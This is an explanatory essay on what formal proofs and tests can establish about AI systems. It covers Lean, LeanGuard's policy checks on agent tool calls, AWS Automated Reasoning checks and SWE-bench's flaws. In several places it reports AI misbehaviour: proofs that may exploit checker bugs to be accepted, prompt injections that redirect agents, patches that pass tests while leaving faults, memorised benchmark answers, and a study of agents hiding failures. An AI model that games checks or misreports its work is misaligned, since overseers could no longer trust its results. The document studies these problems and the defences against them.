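Proofs written by AI need the stricter treatment. Lean's developers put unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the "malicious" category, along with code written to deceive. A company that trains a model by rewarding accepted proofs also rewards any trick that gets a false proof accepted. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, two specialists who sign as Max and Thomas bet $256 on whether, within a year, an AI-generated proof will pass comparator and then take experts at least 48 hours to expose as flawed. Max predicts that this will happen. Thomas expects more soundness bugs and more cheating, but bets against Max, arguing that tricks are brittle and experts can inspect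 a suspect proof in many ways. For instance, writing out the malformed definition from the Collatz disproof as ordinary Lean code produces an error before the definition reaches the kernel.

Thomas's argument is persuasive for a proof that famous mathematicians will argue over. Few people will spend 48 hours on a proof about a refund program, so its vendor has more reason to check the proof with several kernels and let outsiders repeat the check. Neither precaution shows that the theorem is the right one. Lean's developers say that Lean can establish that someone has proved a statement, "but not whether it is the intended statement".

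### The dispute over program proof

Researchers argued about the value of such proofs long before AI could write them. McCarthy (1989) writes in *The Very Idea of Program Verification* that Alan Turing proved a small program correct in 1948. By the 1970s, many computer scientists hoped to do the same for large ones.

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that proofs about programs deserve no confidence because they are so long and dull that nobody will read them. In their view, mathematicians believe a theorem because colleagues have read the proof, repeated it in their own words, and used the result elsewhere without running into trouble, not because of a chain of formal logic. Errors come to light in the same way. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-color theorem stood for eleven years before another mathematician found the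 flaw.

They also doubted that anyone could produce such a proof for software in real use. If a programmer fed a real program to an automatic verifier, they predicted, "The message will never read 'VERIFIED.'" Specifications for real systems fill volumes and change constantly. The payroll of the French national railroad, for example, had more than 3,000 pay rates.

That prediction was wrong. Amazon uses Cedar, a language for rules about who may do what, and its developers have proved in Lean that a request fails whenever any rule forbids it. De Moura reports that they release no version without up-to-date proofs. The claim about unread proofs is also much weaker now, because a kernel checks every step, however tedious the proof. The social process continues, but people now apply it to the kernel and the theorem statement. The Collatz bug came to light because one person published a proof,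 another analyzed it, and the developers explained the failure in public.

Three of their other arguments hold up much better. One is that a requirement starts as an informal wish, so the step from that wish to a formal specification can't itself be a formal proof.

They also argued in 1979 that a proof that a program fits its specification is worth something only if the two have independent origins. This matters more now because an AI system can write the refund program, the specification and the proof. It may misread the shop's policy and put the same misreading into both the program and the specification, in which case the proof will still succeed.

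They also warned of a "Titanic effect", in which designers who believe a system cannot fail remove its safeguards. Their example was Euclid, a programming language whose designers made no special provision for handling errors because they expected all Euclid programs to be verified.

Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist, replied to the paper at the time in *Letter to the Editor*. In a later comment on that reply, he granted that the paper contained excellent observations but objected that it offered a false choice between sensible engineering without verification and an unrealistic form of verification that only the most naive supporters defended. His objection seems right, since a company can prove its payment program correct and still test it.

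The philosopher James Fetzer made a different objection in *Program verification* (1988). He argued that people can prove things about an algorithm, which is a logical structure, but that a program running on a computer is a physical process, whose outcome no deduction can guarantee. A chip may overheat or contain a manufacturing defect. Fetzer concluded that verification as a completely reliable guarantee of performance "is not even a theoretical possibility".

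He was criticizing a view that the computer scientist Tony Hoare had expressed. Hoare wrote that programming is "an exact science" in which pure deduction could in principle reveal all the consequences of running a program. Barwise (1989) quotes the passage in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*.

Ten researchers answered Fetzer in *Editorial Process Verification* (1989), a letter that called his article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They accused him of inventing an opponent, since the technical literature already set out the limits of proof carefully. Fetzer replied that he had never called verification useless, and that he objected to pursuing it in the false belief that it guarantees performance. By then they disagreed more about who had oversold verification than about verification itself.

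Other critics challenged the argument itself. Barwise reports a reply by Bevier, Smith and Young, who conceded that physical circuits do not always behave like their mathematical counterparts. They thought the gap was small enough to ignore, and that if it ruled out proofs about computers, it would rule out mathematical physics too. Barwise mostly agreed, but warned against the "Fallacy of Identification", the mistake of treating a mathematical model as the thing it models. A proof is about the model, and someone has to find out by other means how well the model fits the machine. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, similarly concludes that the argument works only against somebody who thinks proof makes testing unnecessary. Paulson prefers the more specific criticism made by Avra Cohn, who had worked on proofs about the VIPER chip. A year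 after Fetzer's article, Cohn criticized claims that exaggerated what had been proved.

Fetzer was right that a proof by itself guarantees nothing about a physical machine, but proofs can still be useful. The 2026 faults suggest that he focused too much on the hardware. In both the memory overflow and the string-slicing trick, ordinary software between the theorem and the hardware did not behave as the proof assumed. No chip failed, and engineers could find and repair the software faults.

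Cedar's developers have proofs about a model of Cedar written in Lean, but customers use production code written in Rust. Every night, the developers run about 100 million random tests to check whether the two agree. The tests cannot establish agreement in every case, so a careful label would describe the model as proved and the product as tested against the model.

### Why the proofs stop at the model

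In the refund shop, the theorem worth having is that the payment program never refunds an order twice. The proof covers every request the language model could send, so it needs no facts about the model and would still hold if an attacker took control of the agent. Systems that apply formal rules to an agent's actions as it works rely on the same idea. But the theorem is useful only if all refunds go through that program. If the agent can also log in to the payment company's website, it can refund an order twice there.

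Proving something comparable about the language model itself is much harder. A model is also a program, so mathematical proofs about it are possible. It turns a text into a list of probabilities for the next word or word fragment. Someone could prove that the probabilities always add up to one, allowing for rounding, but that specification would also be useless.

A useful specification would have to define, for every conversation a customer might have, whether the customer has agreed to the refund. Nobody has such a definition. De Millo and colleagues had already noticed the same problem in numerical methods that engineers relied on even though the requirements on their inputs were "not even formulable".

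Even with a definition, a proof about a language model would have little structure to follow. The proof about S(*n*) followed the program's structure, with one part for 0 and another for each larger number. A language model has billions of numbers set by training, and no line of code in it corresponds to "refund an order only once".

Researchers have proved narrow properties of small neural networks, for example that changing an input within a small, stated range cannot change the answer. Such a property makes sense for a brightness level or a speed, but it does not carry over easily to language, where adding the word "not" should reverse the answer and adding a page of pleasantries should not change it.

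Most current verification effort goes into the software around models, and AI is making that work faster. De Moura describes a project in which Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist, used Claude to write 39,000 lines of Lean about the safety checker of a programming language. The project took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Max and Thomas describe a growing, funded push to rebuild important software so that it is secure by construction, partly because its backers doubt that developers will align AI models quickly enough.

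Amazon's project to build a verified compiler for Trainium, its AI chip, comes closer to the model. It has about 200,000 lines of Lean so far, and its long-term goal is a proof that the chip's machine code does what the source program specifies. This would rule out a class of expensive errors in training and running models. But a correctly compiled model can still send a refund to the wrong account if its training has made it likely to do so.

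## Formal rules applied to an agent's actions and answers

A program that stands between the model and the payment system can stop such a refund without any proof about the model. Developers apply formal rules to both an agent's actions and its answers. An action is a tool call, which already has a fixed form: the name of a tool, an order number, an amount, and a destination. An answer to a customer is ordinary prose, so a language model has to translate it into logic before any rule can apply, which greatly weakens what a proof can establish.

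### Checking a refund before the money moves

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that checks every tool call an agent proposes against a policy written in Lean. Suppose a customer who paid by credit card persuades a shop's agent to refund the order to a PayPal account. LeanGuard intercepts the agent's tool call before it reaches the payment system.

LeanGuard then gathers trusted evidence. A program called an adapter looks up the order's owner and payment method in the shop's database. LeanGuard also keeps its own journal of earlier events, such as refunds already sent. It treats the agent's call as untrusted and never counts text the agent has read as evidence, so an email containing "the customer has already approved this" has no effect on the decision.

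The customer confirms the action on a trusted screen. The resulting record covers only that exact action, including its amount and destination, and can be used only once. For example, if she approves $40 to her own card, the record does not authorize $400, or $40 to someone else's card.

The policy contains up to three kinds of rules. A permit authorizes a class of actions, such as refunds, and LeanGuard refuses any call that has no permit. A requirement is a condition that must also hold, and all three of the shop's rules would be requirements. A forbid blocks an action outright, such as exporting passwords. The complete decision is:

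**allow = some permit holds, and every applicable requirement holds, and no applicable forbid holds, and no check ends in an error**

The last condition is easy to underestimate. If a rule forbids refunds above $500 and a call omits the amount, a carelessly written program might treat the refund as within the limit and allow it. LeanGuard treats the missing amount as an error and refuses the call.

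Enforcing "only once" also requires memory of past events, so the policy language can refer to them. LeanGuard records an approved refund before sending it to the payment system. If the connection then fails and nobody knows whether the money moved, the record remains and the agent cannot simply try again.

Sankar and colleagues wrote a separate mathematical definition of what policies in this language mean, then proved in Lean that the program's decisions agree with it. The resulting theorem is that any call LeanGuard allows satisfies the policy, for every policy in the language and every possible history of events. Lean checks the proofs when someone builds the policy, so LeanGuard only has to evaluate the rules while the agent is working.

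The theorem concerns the evidence LeanGuard receives. It holds in the real shop only if the adapter reports the database accurately, every consequential call goes through LeanGuard, and the rest of the trusted base works. The guarantee is also relative to the policy as written. If the shop's programmer writes "any payment method on the account" instead of "the original payment method", LeanGuard will allow a refund to a PayPal account that a thief linked yesterday.

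### What LeanGuard stopped, and at what cost

The researchers tested five small to medium-sized Qwen models on 278 customer-service tasks from τ²-Bench. They translated the parts of the benchmark's retail, airline and telecom policies that a program can enforce on tool calls. A model drafted the rules and people corrected them. The final version has 45 rules in 583 lines of Lean.

Without LeanGuard, the agents executed at least 33 calls that the Lean policy forbids, in 28 of 1,390 conversations. The count is a minimum because the researchers could not check afterwards whether customers had consented. With LeanGuard, the agents executed none, but the researchers acknowledge that this is guaranteed by design, since LeanGuard forwards only the calls it has allowed. Two other guards, ToolSafe and Progent, let violations through in 1.6% and 2.6% of conversations, but the comparison favors LeanGuard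 because it counts violations of LeanGuard's own policy.

The agents completed 72.7% of tasks without LeanGuard and 68.9% with it. When refusals also included the broken rule and a hint, the agents completed 70.9%, and the remaining drop could be chance. The retail tasks are more relevant to the refund shop, and success on those fell from 73.9% to 66.0% even with the hints. One retail rule was stricter than the benchmark's policy and blocked 158 calls, which may explain part of the loss.

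Another LeanGuard experiment used Lean to correct refused calls. Lean found a provably acceptable replacement for 88 of the 252 calls refused because of a wrong value, and 64 of those replacements simply sent a refund to the original payment method. The experiment was offline, so no agent received the corrections. A correction that satisfies the policy may still not suit the customer, who might have asked for a refund to PayPal because she had closed the card she paid with.

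LeanGuard had a more dramatic effect on DTap, a set of simulated applications for testing attacks on agents. It reduced the success rate of direct prompt injections, in which the attacker gives the agent malicious instructions, from 57.9% to 5.9%. For indirect injections, which hide the instructions in data the agent reads, the rate fell from 22.3% to 3.8%.

But success on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. The researchers had given the agents permission to read records but not to change them, so an agent could not book a trip or place a trade even for a legitimate user. In travel, finance and law, the agents completed no legitimate tasks. Telecom tasks seldom required changes, and there the success rate on legitimate tasks stayed at about 75% while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

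A shop's refund agent must be able to issue refunds, so the shop would need to know how often attacks succeed when the agent has that power. This experiment doesn't provide that figure, and the researchers say that the read-only setup overstates the protection.

In all 289 attacks that still succeeded, LeanGuard allowed no call that changed anything. The harm was in what the agent wrote, which a guard on tool calls cannot stop. Examples include a wrong bill amount and a request for passport details under a false pretext.

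### How zero violations and flagged conversations can both be true

The researchers also had a language model judge whether the agents had broken the benchmark's written policy. It flagged 9.7% of conversations without LeanGuard and 5.6% with it. With hints, it flagged 6.5%, which is not significantly different from 5.6%.

The zero and the 5.6% measure compliance with different specifications. LeanGuard enforces the Lean policy, while the judge uses the original English policy, which covers more. For example, the English policy limits when an agent may hand a customer over to a human, but the Lean policy has no rule about it, so an agent that hands over too early violates only the English policy.

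The 5.6% is only approximate because the judge makes mistakes. It is the largest of the five tested models, so it grades its own conversations along with those of the others. It also sees less than LeanGuard does. These are the 85 calls it flagged in the runs without hints:

| What the flag was about | Calls |
|---|---|
| Consent, where LeanGuard had a matching confirmation | 33 |
| Facts in LeanGuard's evidence that the judge could not see | 15 |
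| Handing the customer over to a human | 12 |
| Consent, where the Lean policy requires no confirmation | 11 |
| The order in which the agent handled requests | 9 |
| Other, including calls that only read data | 5 |

Some of the 15 flags about unseen facts concern cases where the agent switched on a customer's roaming because the phone line was abroad. The judge had no information about where the line was.

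The 33 flags about confirmed actions should not be dismissed in the same way. The experiment had no real confirmation screen, so another model read the conversation and decided whether the customer had agreed. When the researchers audited the flagged conversations from the runs with hints, they found some faulty confirmations, including one that ignored the customer's spending limit. The theorem guarantees that an unused confirmation record exists, but it does not cover the step that turns a reply such as "fine, whatever" into a record. The judge may also have missed violations, so 5.6% is neither a maximum nor a minimum.

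### Checking an answer in ordinary language

Structured data is easier to check than prose, even without proof. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) describes a system for damage reports on medical devices. It compares dates and serial numbers exactly and gives free text a similarity score. It caught over 83% of invented details in the structured parts and 72% of those in the free text.

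Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, goes further and applies logic to free text. Its Automated Reasoning checks are meant for chatbots that answer questions about a company's rules, as Air Canada's did. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) explains how the checks work, using the example of a park with complicated admission prices.

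First, a language model turns the park's price list into variables and logical rules. One variable records whether it is low season, and one rule sets the low-season fee at 75% of the normal $50. People can then inspect and correct the rules, though this step is optional.

Now a customer writes that she is a senior, wants to visit in low season, and has $35.40. The chatbot answers that this isn't enough to get in. Language models translate the exchange into premises (a senior, low season, $35.40) and a conclusion (no entry). By default, the system reports the text as ambiguous unless three translations agree in meaning.

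The last step uses a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of formulas. The solver looks for a case in which the rules and premises hold but the conclusion is false. If no such case exists, the result is "valid". If the conclusion is false whenever the rules and premises hold, the result is "invalid". If the conclusion is true in some such cases and false in others, the result is "satisfiable", and the solver gives an example of each.

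The result for the park example is "satisfiable". With the 40% senior discount, a $10 processing fee and 10% tax, admission costs $35.75, which is 35 cents too much. But the park also sells credits worth a dollar for 60 cents each. Using them cuts the discount to 25%, which raises the price before tax to about $38.13, but 15 credits cost $9 and cover $15 of that price. The customer then spends about $32.13 before tax and $35.34 after it, so she can get in. Two Claude models that judged the chatbot's answer directly missed this and approved the answer.

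The solver has a real advantage in this example, but what it proves depends on how the model translated the price list into rules. The price list applies the tax to "the final expense", which the researchers take to mean the $32.13 that the customer spends. Someone else might take it to mean the $38.13 fee. The tax would then be $3.81, the total after credits would be $35.94, and the chatbot would have been right to say no.

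So the system proves only the step from translated rules and premises to a verdict. The translations of the policy and of each answer are a model's guesses. Agreement between three translations makes a random mistake less likely, but they could still contain related mistakes. A person can correct the translated policy once and reuse it, but nobody checks the translation of each new answer.

AWS's product documentation, *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, gives an example of what translation can lose. A student writes, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." If the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake, the translation would include the note but omit that it is fake, and the checks might deem the statement valid.

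The premises are another weak point, because the solver takes them as given. Suppose the shop accepts returns for 30 days, and its chatbot tells a customer that she can return her order on March 20 because it arrived on March 3. This conclusion follows from the rule and the stated delivery date, but if the order arrived in January, the customer cannot return it.

### Errors in formalization

*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) defines a correct formalization as a formula that is both sound and complete. Let *I* be the set of behaviors the user intends to allow, and *F* the set the formula allows. The formula is sound if *F* ⊆ *I*, meaning it allows nothing unintended, and complete if *I* ⊆ *F*, meaning it allows everything intended.

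In the refund shop, the rule "the refund goes to a card on the account" is unsound because it allows a refund to the wrong card. It is also incomplete if some customers paid by gift card, because it rejects their legitimate refunds. Such translation errors cause false acceptances and false rejections, respectively, even when every proof is correct.

Only the user knows *I*, so no program can confirm that *F* equals *I*, but a program can catch some mistakes. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a system that turns an agent's instructions into Cedar policies. The system uses ordinary software to check the policies for contradictions and for rules that have no effect, and it uses a model to assess whether they match the original meaning. The paper calls the result a "verified" policy set, although the check on meaning is only the model's assessment.

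Another approach is to translate a statement into logic, back into English, and into logic again, then test whether the two formulas are equivalent. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett do this in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) reports that repeatedly translating requirements for medical devices exposes ambiguity. When the translations differ, someone should review the original sentence.

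A successful proof is poor evidence that the translation into logic was faithful. Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026), in *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, had a model translate everyday reasoning into logic for Isabelle, a proof checker similar to Lean. With one method of repeated revision, Isabelle accepted 99.7% of the results, but only 66.3% were both accepted and faithful to the original. A model judged faithfulness, so the 66.3% figure is uncertain, but the gap is large enough to take seriously.

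Real policies are harder to translate because their rules have exceptions. Bayless and colleagues tried Ryanair's refund policy, which begins with a rule that passengers who miss a flight that operated get no refund. Later it lists exceptions, including passengers the airline refused to board. The automatic translation made both statements absolute, so they contradicted each other, and the system rejected a correct answer about denied boarding as "impossible".

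That mistake was visible, but a mistake in translating an ambiguous rule may not be. The policy also says passengers "may be entitled" to a refund after a five-hour delay, without making clear whether this includes passengers who flew anyway. Only the airline can settle which reading is right, and a translator that picks one may produce no contradiction to reveal the problem.

Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) argue in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* that even a faithful translation can mislead the reader. People infer more from a sentence than follows from it logically. Suppose a refund will go to the customer's card. Then "your refund will go to your card or your PayPal account" is also true, because an "or" statement is true when either half is true. The solver would accept it, but most customers would think PayPal was possible.

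### What Amazon's 99% measures

When AWS released Automated Reasoning checks in August 2025, it advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" and "provable assurance". AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) doesn't identify the test that produced the 99% figure. A reader would probably assume the checks recognize about 99 of every 100 correct answers.

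The paper by Bayless and colleagues, published three months later, reports almost the opposite. In its strictest setting, the system confirmed only 15.6% of correct answers. Its overall accuracy, the share of all answers it classified correctly, was 42.7%. The figure near 99% is what the researchers call soundness, which was 99.2%:

**soundness = 1 − (wrong answers approved / all answers checked)**

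This figure is the number of errors of one kind divided by the number of all answers, including the correct ones. It is unrelated to whether a formalization is sound or to soundness bugs in Lean.

The test used ConditionalQA, a collection of questions about policy documents whose answers depend on conditions. The researchers created wrong answers by deleting a condition, reversing a claim or combining contradictory claims, and added questions that the documents could not answer. In a later version of the paper under the same title, An, Bayless and colleagues ran 563 examples three times each, which gave 1,131 decisions about correct answers and 558 about wrong ones. Nobody had corrected the translated policies by hand.

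| Checker | Correct answers confirmed, of 1,131 | Wrong answers approved, of 558 | Share of approvals that were right | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's, three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 94.4% | 99.4% |
| Amazon's, two of three agree | 191 | 14 | 93.2% | 99.2% |
| Amazon's, one translation | 317 | 27 | 92.2% | 98.4% |
| Three model judges agree | 366 | 30 | 92.4% | 98.2% |
| Approves everything | 1,131 | 558 | 67.0% | 67.0% |
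| Approves nothing | 0 | 0 | none approved | 100% |

The last two rows are calculations added for comparison. The strictest version of Amazon's system failed to confirm 962 of the correct answers (85%). Its overall accuracy was 42.4%, whereas the accuracy from approving every answer would have been 67.0%.

The checker still approved only a third as many wrong answers as three model judges that had to agree, which matters when a false promise could do a lot of harm. Requiring three translations to agree, instead of relying on one, reduced wrong approvals from 27 to 10. The method of proof was the same in both cases, so many of the wrong approvals must have come from the translation.

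An and colleagues defend soundness as the measure their customers need, arguing that a company running a chatbot wants to know what share of all requests will lead to a wrong approval. They acknowledge that the measure rewards a checker for giving no verdict, and they also report the share of correct answers confirmed. But for a customer who sees an approved answer, it is more useful to know that about one approval in 18 was wrong.

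Soundness also depends heavily on the chatbot's accuracy. If 95% of its answers are right, a checker that approves one wrong answer in five still has 99% soundness. The false acceptance rate, which was 1.8% in Amazon's strictest setting, is more informative.

At these rates, if a refund chatbot got 800 of 1,000 answers right, about 119 right answers and 4 wrong ones would be approved. About 97% of the approved answers would be right. The other 877 answers would have to be handled some other way, although about 681 of them were right.

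An and colleagues suggest passing such answers to an employee or having the chatbot revise them. In a test with policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share judged valid from 9% to 46%. The checker itself did the judging, so some of the new passes may be incorrect. Livshits (2026), in *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, doubts that people will handle the remaining cases well. He is writing about programmers, who tend to accept whatever an AI system proposes, but an employee with 877 answers to read may do the same.

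Human correction of the policy seems more promising. After people spent several hours correcting the Ryanair rules, the system confirmed 20 of 44 correct answers, up from 11, and approved none of 18 wrong ones, down from two. With only 18 wrong answers tested, the actual rate of approving wrong answers could still be around 15%, and the people correcting the rules had already used some of the test questions. The wrong answers in the main test were mostly artificial, and the researchers note that real chatbots may make other kinds of errors.

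### "Provable assurance" and its limits

AWS still uses the strong language. Its *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeats the 99% figure and promises "mathematical guarantees rather than probabilistic testing". In another article, AWS writes that the system "never asserts something it cannot prove". Byron Cook, one of the paper's authors, told VentureBeat that the checks work by proving that a model did not hallucinate.

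These statements are defensible only as descriptions of the solver. Each of the 10 wrong approvals in the test also came with a proof, because the solver had shown that the translated answer followed from the translated rules. AWS is selling a check on English, but the guarantee does not cover the English rules or the English answer.

The documentation is much more careful. It says that a "valid" result covers only what the policy's variables capture, and that the accuracy of the checks depends on translation by a model. The checks don't protect against prompt injection. They also operate in "detect mode only", so they report a problem and the customer's software has to decide whether to block the answer. An accurate advertisement would say that the system proves whether a model's translation of an answer follows from a reviewed translation of the policy, and would give both error rates.

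AWS now uses similar language about agents' actions. *AWS executives* (Faye, 2026) reports that the company's executives think "provable trust" is moving agents into production. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) covers the launch of Greenlight, which *AWS re:Invent* (Faisal, 2026) describes as a preview service that keeps agents within limits a company sets. Amazon's security chief, Steve Schmidt, said that AWS applies automated reasoning to access controls and other critical outcomes (EconoTimes, *AWS Uses Automated Reasoning to Verify AI-Agent Access Controls*, 2026).

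Access controls suit formal proof because a tool call has a fixed form and the question of who may use which tool has an exact answer. But companies write Greenlight's rules in plain language, so a formal guarantee again depends on an accurate translation into formal rules. Before relying on the guarantee, the refund shop should ask to see the formal version of "only to the original payment method" and test whether the system blocks a refund to a gift card.

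## What running tests can and cannot establish

A tester can request a refund to a gift card and watch what the system does. Unlike a proof, a test doesn't require translating a rule into logic, but it covers only the cases somebody tries.

### The parts of a test

A test has an input, an expected result, an environment and a pass rule. In the gift-card test, the input is the customer's messages plus a database showing that she paid by credit card. The expected result is that no money reaches the gift card. The environment includes the model version, the agent's instructions and a dummy bank. The pass rule determines whether the actual result matches the expected one, for instance by checking the dummy bank's records afterwards.

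A mistake in any of the four can make a pass worthless. If the pass rule looks for "I can't do that" in the agent's reply, an agent that apologizes and then sends the money anyway will pass. An agent that crashes on the first message will also pass if the test requires only that no money reaches the gift card. So the shop also needs a test in which a customer asks for a legitimate refund and the money has to arrive.

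Good work can fail a test because of the environment the test runs in. The research group Epoch AI reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that it leaves out 16 of that coding benchmark's 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its systems. For example, some tests need network access, which Epoch AI blocks to prevent cheating.

### One change or a whole agent

Some tests check a single piece of work. For example, if an agent edits a payment program and the developers run the program's tests, the result applies to that version of the code. Code that passes will usually pass again tomorrow, because it stays the same between runs.

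An agent that uses a language model may respond differently to the same message next time, so one successful conversation shows very little. Developers therefore run many simulated conversations and report a success rate, as they do with τ²-Bench's customer-service tasks. The rate is an average, so it doesn't show whether the agent handled a particular refund correctly.

Coding benchmarks test each code change an agent writes and score the agent by the share that pass. A vendor can advertise that score but can't use it to call a customer's new code "verified", because nobody has tested that code.

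### What a clean record allows

Suppose the refund agent gets through 300 test conversations without a mistake. If its true failure rate is *q* and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

**(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q ≈ 3/n**

If *n* independent runs produce no failures, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate *q* is below about 3/*n*. The 3 appears because ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − *q*) is close to −*q* when *q* is small.

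| Clean runs | Failure rate could still be about | Failures in 10,000 actions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

A shop that issues 10,000 refunds a month could therefore get 100 bad ones from an agent that passed all 300 test runs. The real number may be much lower, but 300 runs are too few to show that. A single failure would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

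Few developers who report zero failures also publish an upper bound on the failure rate. Ghosh (2026) does so in *Truthgate*, a study of whether coding agents report honestly on tasks they cannot complete. In a pilot, a small model hid no failures in 36 runs, and Ghosh gives the hidden-failure rate as likely below about 8%. That figure pools three versions of the agent's instructions, with 12 runs each. For any one version, 12 runs without a hidden failure are consistent with a rate as high as about 22%.

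The runs also have to be independent. If the shop's testers wrote ten customer scripts and ran each one 30 times, they have 300 runs but only ten situations. If none of the ten scripts mentions a gift card, running them another 300 times won't show how the agent handles gift cards. The testers have to restart the count when the vendor changes the model or its instructions.

The bound applies only to conversations like the ones tested. A shop that tests its agent in March, with buyers returning their own purchases, learns little about January, when people return gifts. The agent could fail on 50% of gift returns without contradicting the March results.

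Attackers make this much worse because they choose their inputs. If 1% of possible wordings make the agent send a refund to the wrong account, an attacker who tries 300 of them at random has a 95% chance of finding one that works. The attacker can then reuse that wording, which makes the average failure rate irrelevant.

Software repairs have the same weakness. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, who work for the password-manager company 1Password, had two leading models repair six serious security vulnerabilities under various conditions. The models often added code that passed the tests but left the underlying fault, or blocked only some of the ways an attacker could reach it. The researchers chose complex vulnerabilities, so the low success rate may not apply to simpler ones.

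### What "Verified" meant in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, is a set of real problems that users reported in 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to write its own fix. One group of tests must fail on the old code and pass once the problem is gone. A second group, called regression tests, must pass both before and after the change, to check that it hasn't broken anything else. The model doesn't see either group.

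Some of these tests rejected correct fixes, and some problem descriptions were too vague to act on. In 2024, OpenAI worked with software developers to review 1,699 tasks, with three reviewers for each, and kept 500. SWE-bench describes the result as "human-validated", meaning that reviewers checked whether the descriptions were clear, the tests were correct and the tasks were solvable.

"Verified" therefore described the tasks. By the engineering definitions, the review was closer to validation, because the reviewers checked whether the tests were the right requirement. When a model scores 80%, its changes have passed the tests on 80% of the tasks, and no person needs to have looked at any of those changes.

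The screening missed a lot. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or 82 tasks:

| Flaw | Share of the 138 | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The tests demand implementation details that the description doesn't require | 35.5% | 49 |
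| The tests check for features that the description omits | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |

One set of tests loads a function called get_annotation, a name that appears nowhere in the task description, so a correct fix that gives the function another name fails. In another task, the description covers only one of the three problems the original programmer fixed, but the tests check all three.

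The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model found hard, where bad tests are likely to be more common, so it is easy to misquote as a rate for the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of all 500, which is a minimum because the audit didn't cover the other 362. Even that minimum is well above the 5–10% error rate that Epoch AI had estimated earlier. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

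Choosing tasks this way also made the audit poor at finding tests that are too lenient, because most tests that accept a wrong fix would belong to tasks that o3 appeared to solve.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training. It had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. For certain tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model recalled in its reasoning which version of the software had introduced it.

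These examples show that some answers leaked, but not how many points of a score come from memory. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists Claude Opus 5 at 97% as of September 1, 2026, or about 15 failures in 500 tasks. If Vals AI used the original tests throughout, the model passed at least 67 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had judged extremely difficult or impossible. Nobody can tell from the score whether the engineers were too pessimistic, the model is good at guessing what a test requires, or it remembered the answers.

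In February, OpenAI advised developers to switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* retracts that advice, after a second audit led the company to estimate that about 30% of the newer tasks were broken too. This time the auditors also looked for lenient tests. In 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the fault human reviewers named most often was low coverage, which lets an incomplete fix pass. A review that relied more on AI agents put the figure at 4.1%.

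Lenient tests are a worse problem than overly strict ones for anyone relying on a pass, because they pass bad code rather than making a good agent look bad.

### Code that passes its tests and fails review

METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a software project, from three SWE-bench Verified projects. They reviewed 296 changes written by five models from 2024 and 2025 and 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted, without being told which were which. Most of the model-written changes had passed the benchmark's tests.

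The maintainers would have accepted only 68% of the human changes, so their judgments are not a perfectly consistent standard. After adjusting for this, METR still found that the maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI changes that had passed the tests.

Their reasons varied. Some changes had passed the tests even though they didn't fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests didn't check. The experiment also somewhat disadvantaged the agents, because they couldn't revise their work after feedback as a human contributor would. Newer models may do better.

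Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, built the FrontierCode benchmark around the standard maintainers use to accept changes (Lu, Pan and colleagues, *Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026). More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. For every task, they listed "blockers", faults that would make them refuse a change. Ordinary tests check for some of these faults, and other checks limit how much of the code a change may touch.

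In one task, the model had to write a function for printing warnings and use it everywhere in the program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The screen output was exactly right, so a test of it would pass. But if somebody later changed where the function sends its messages, only the first line of each long warning would go to the new place. The maintainer had made this a blocker.

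Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 27, 2026) introduces a version of the benchmark with larger tasks and 43% more blocking criteria. The new version also gives more weight to thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the user has mentioned only one place. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score in the first results, at 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the previous version.

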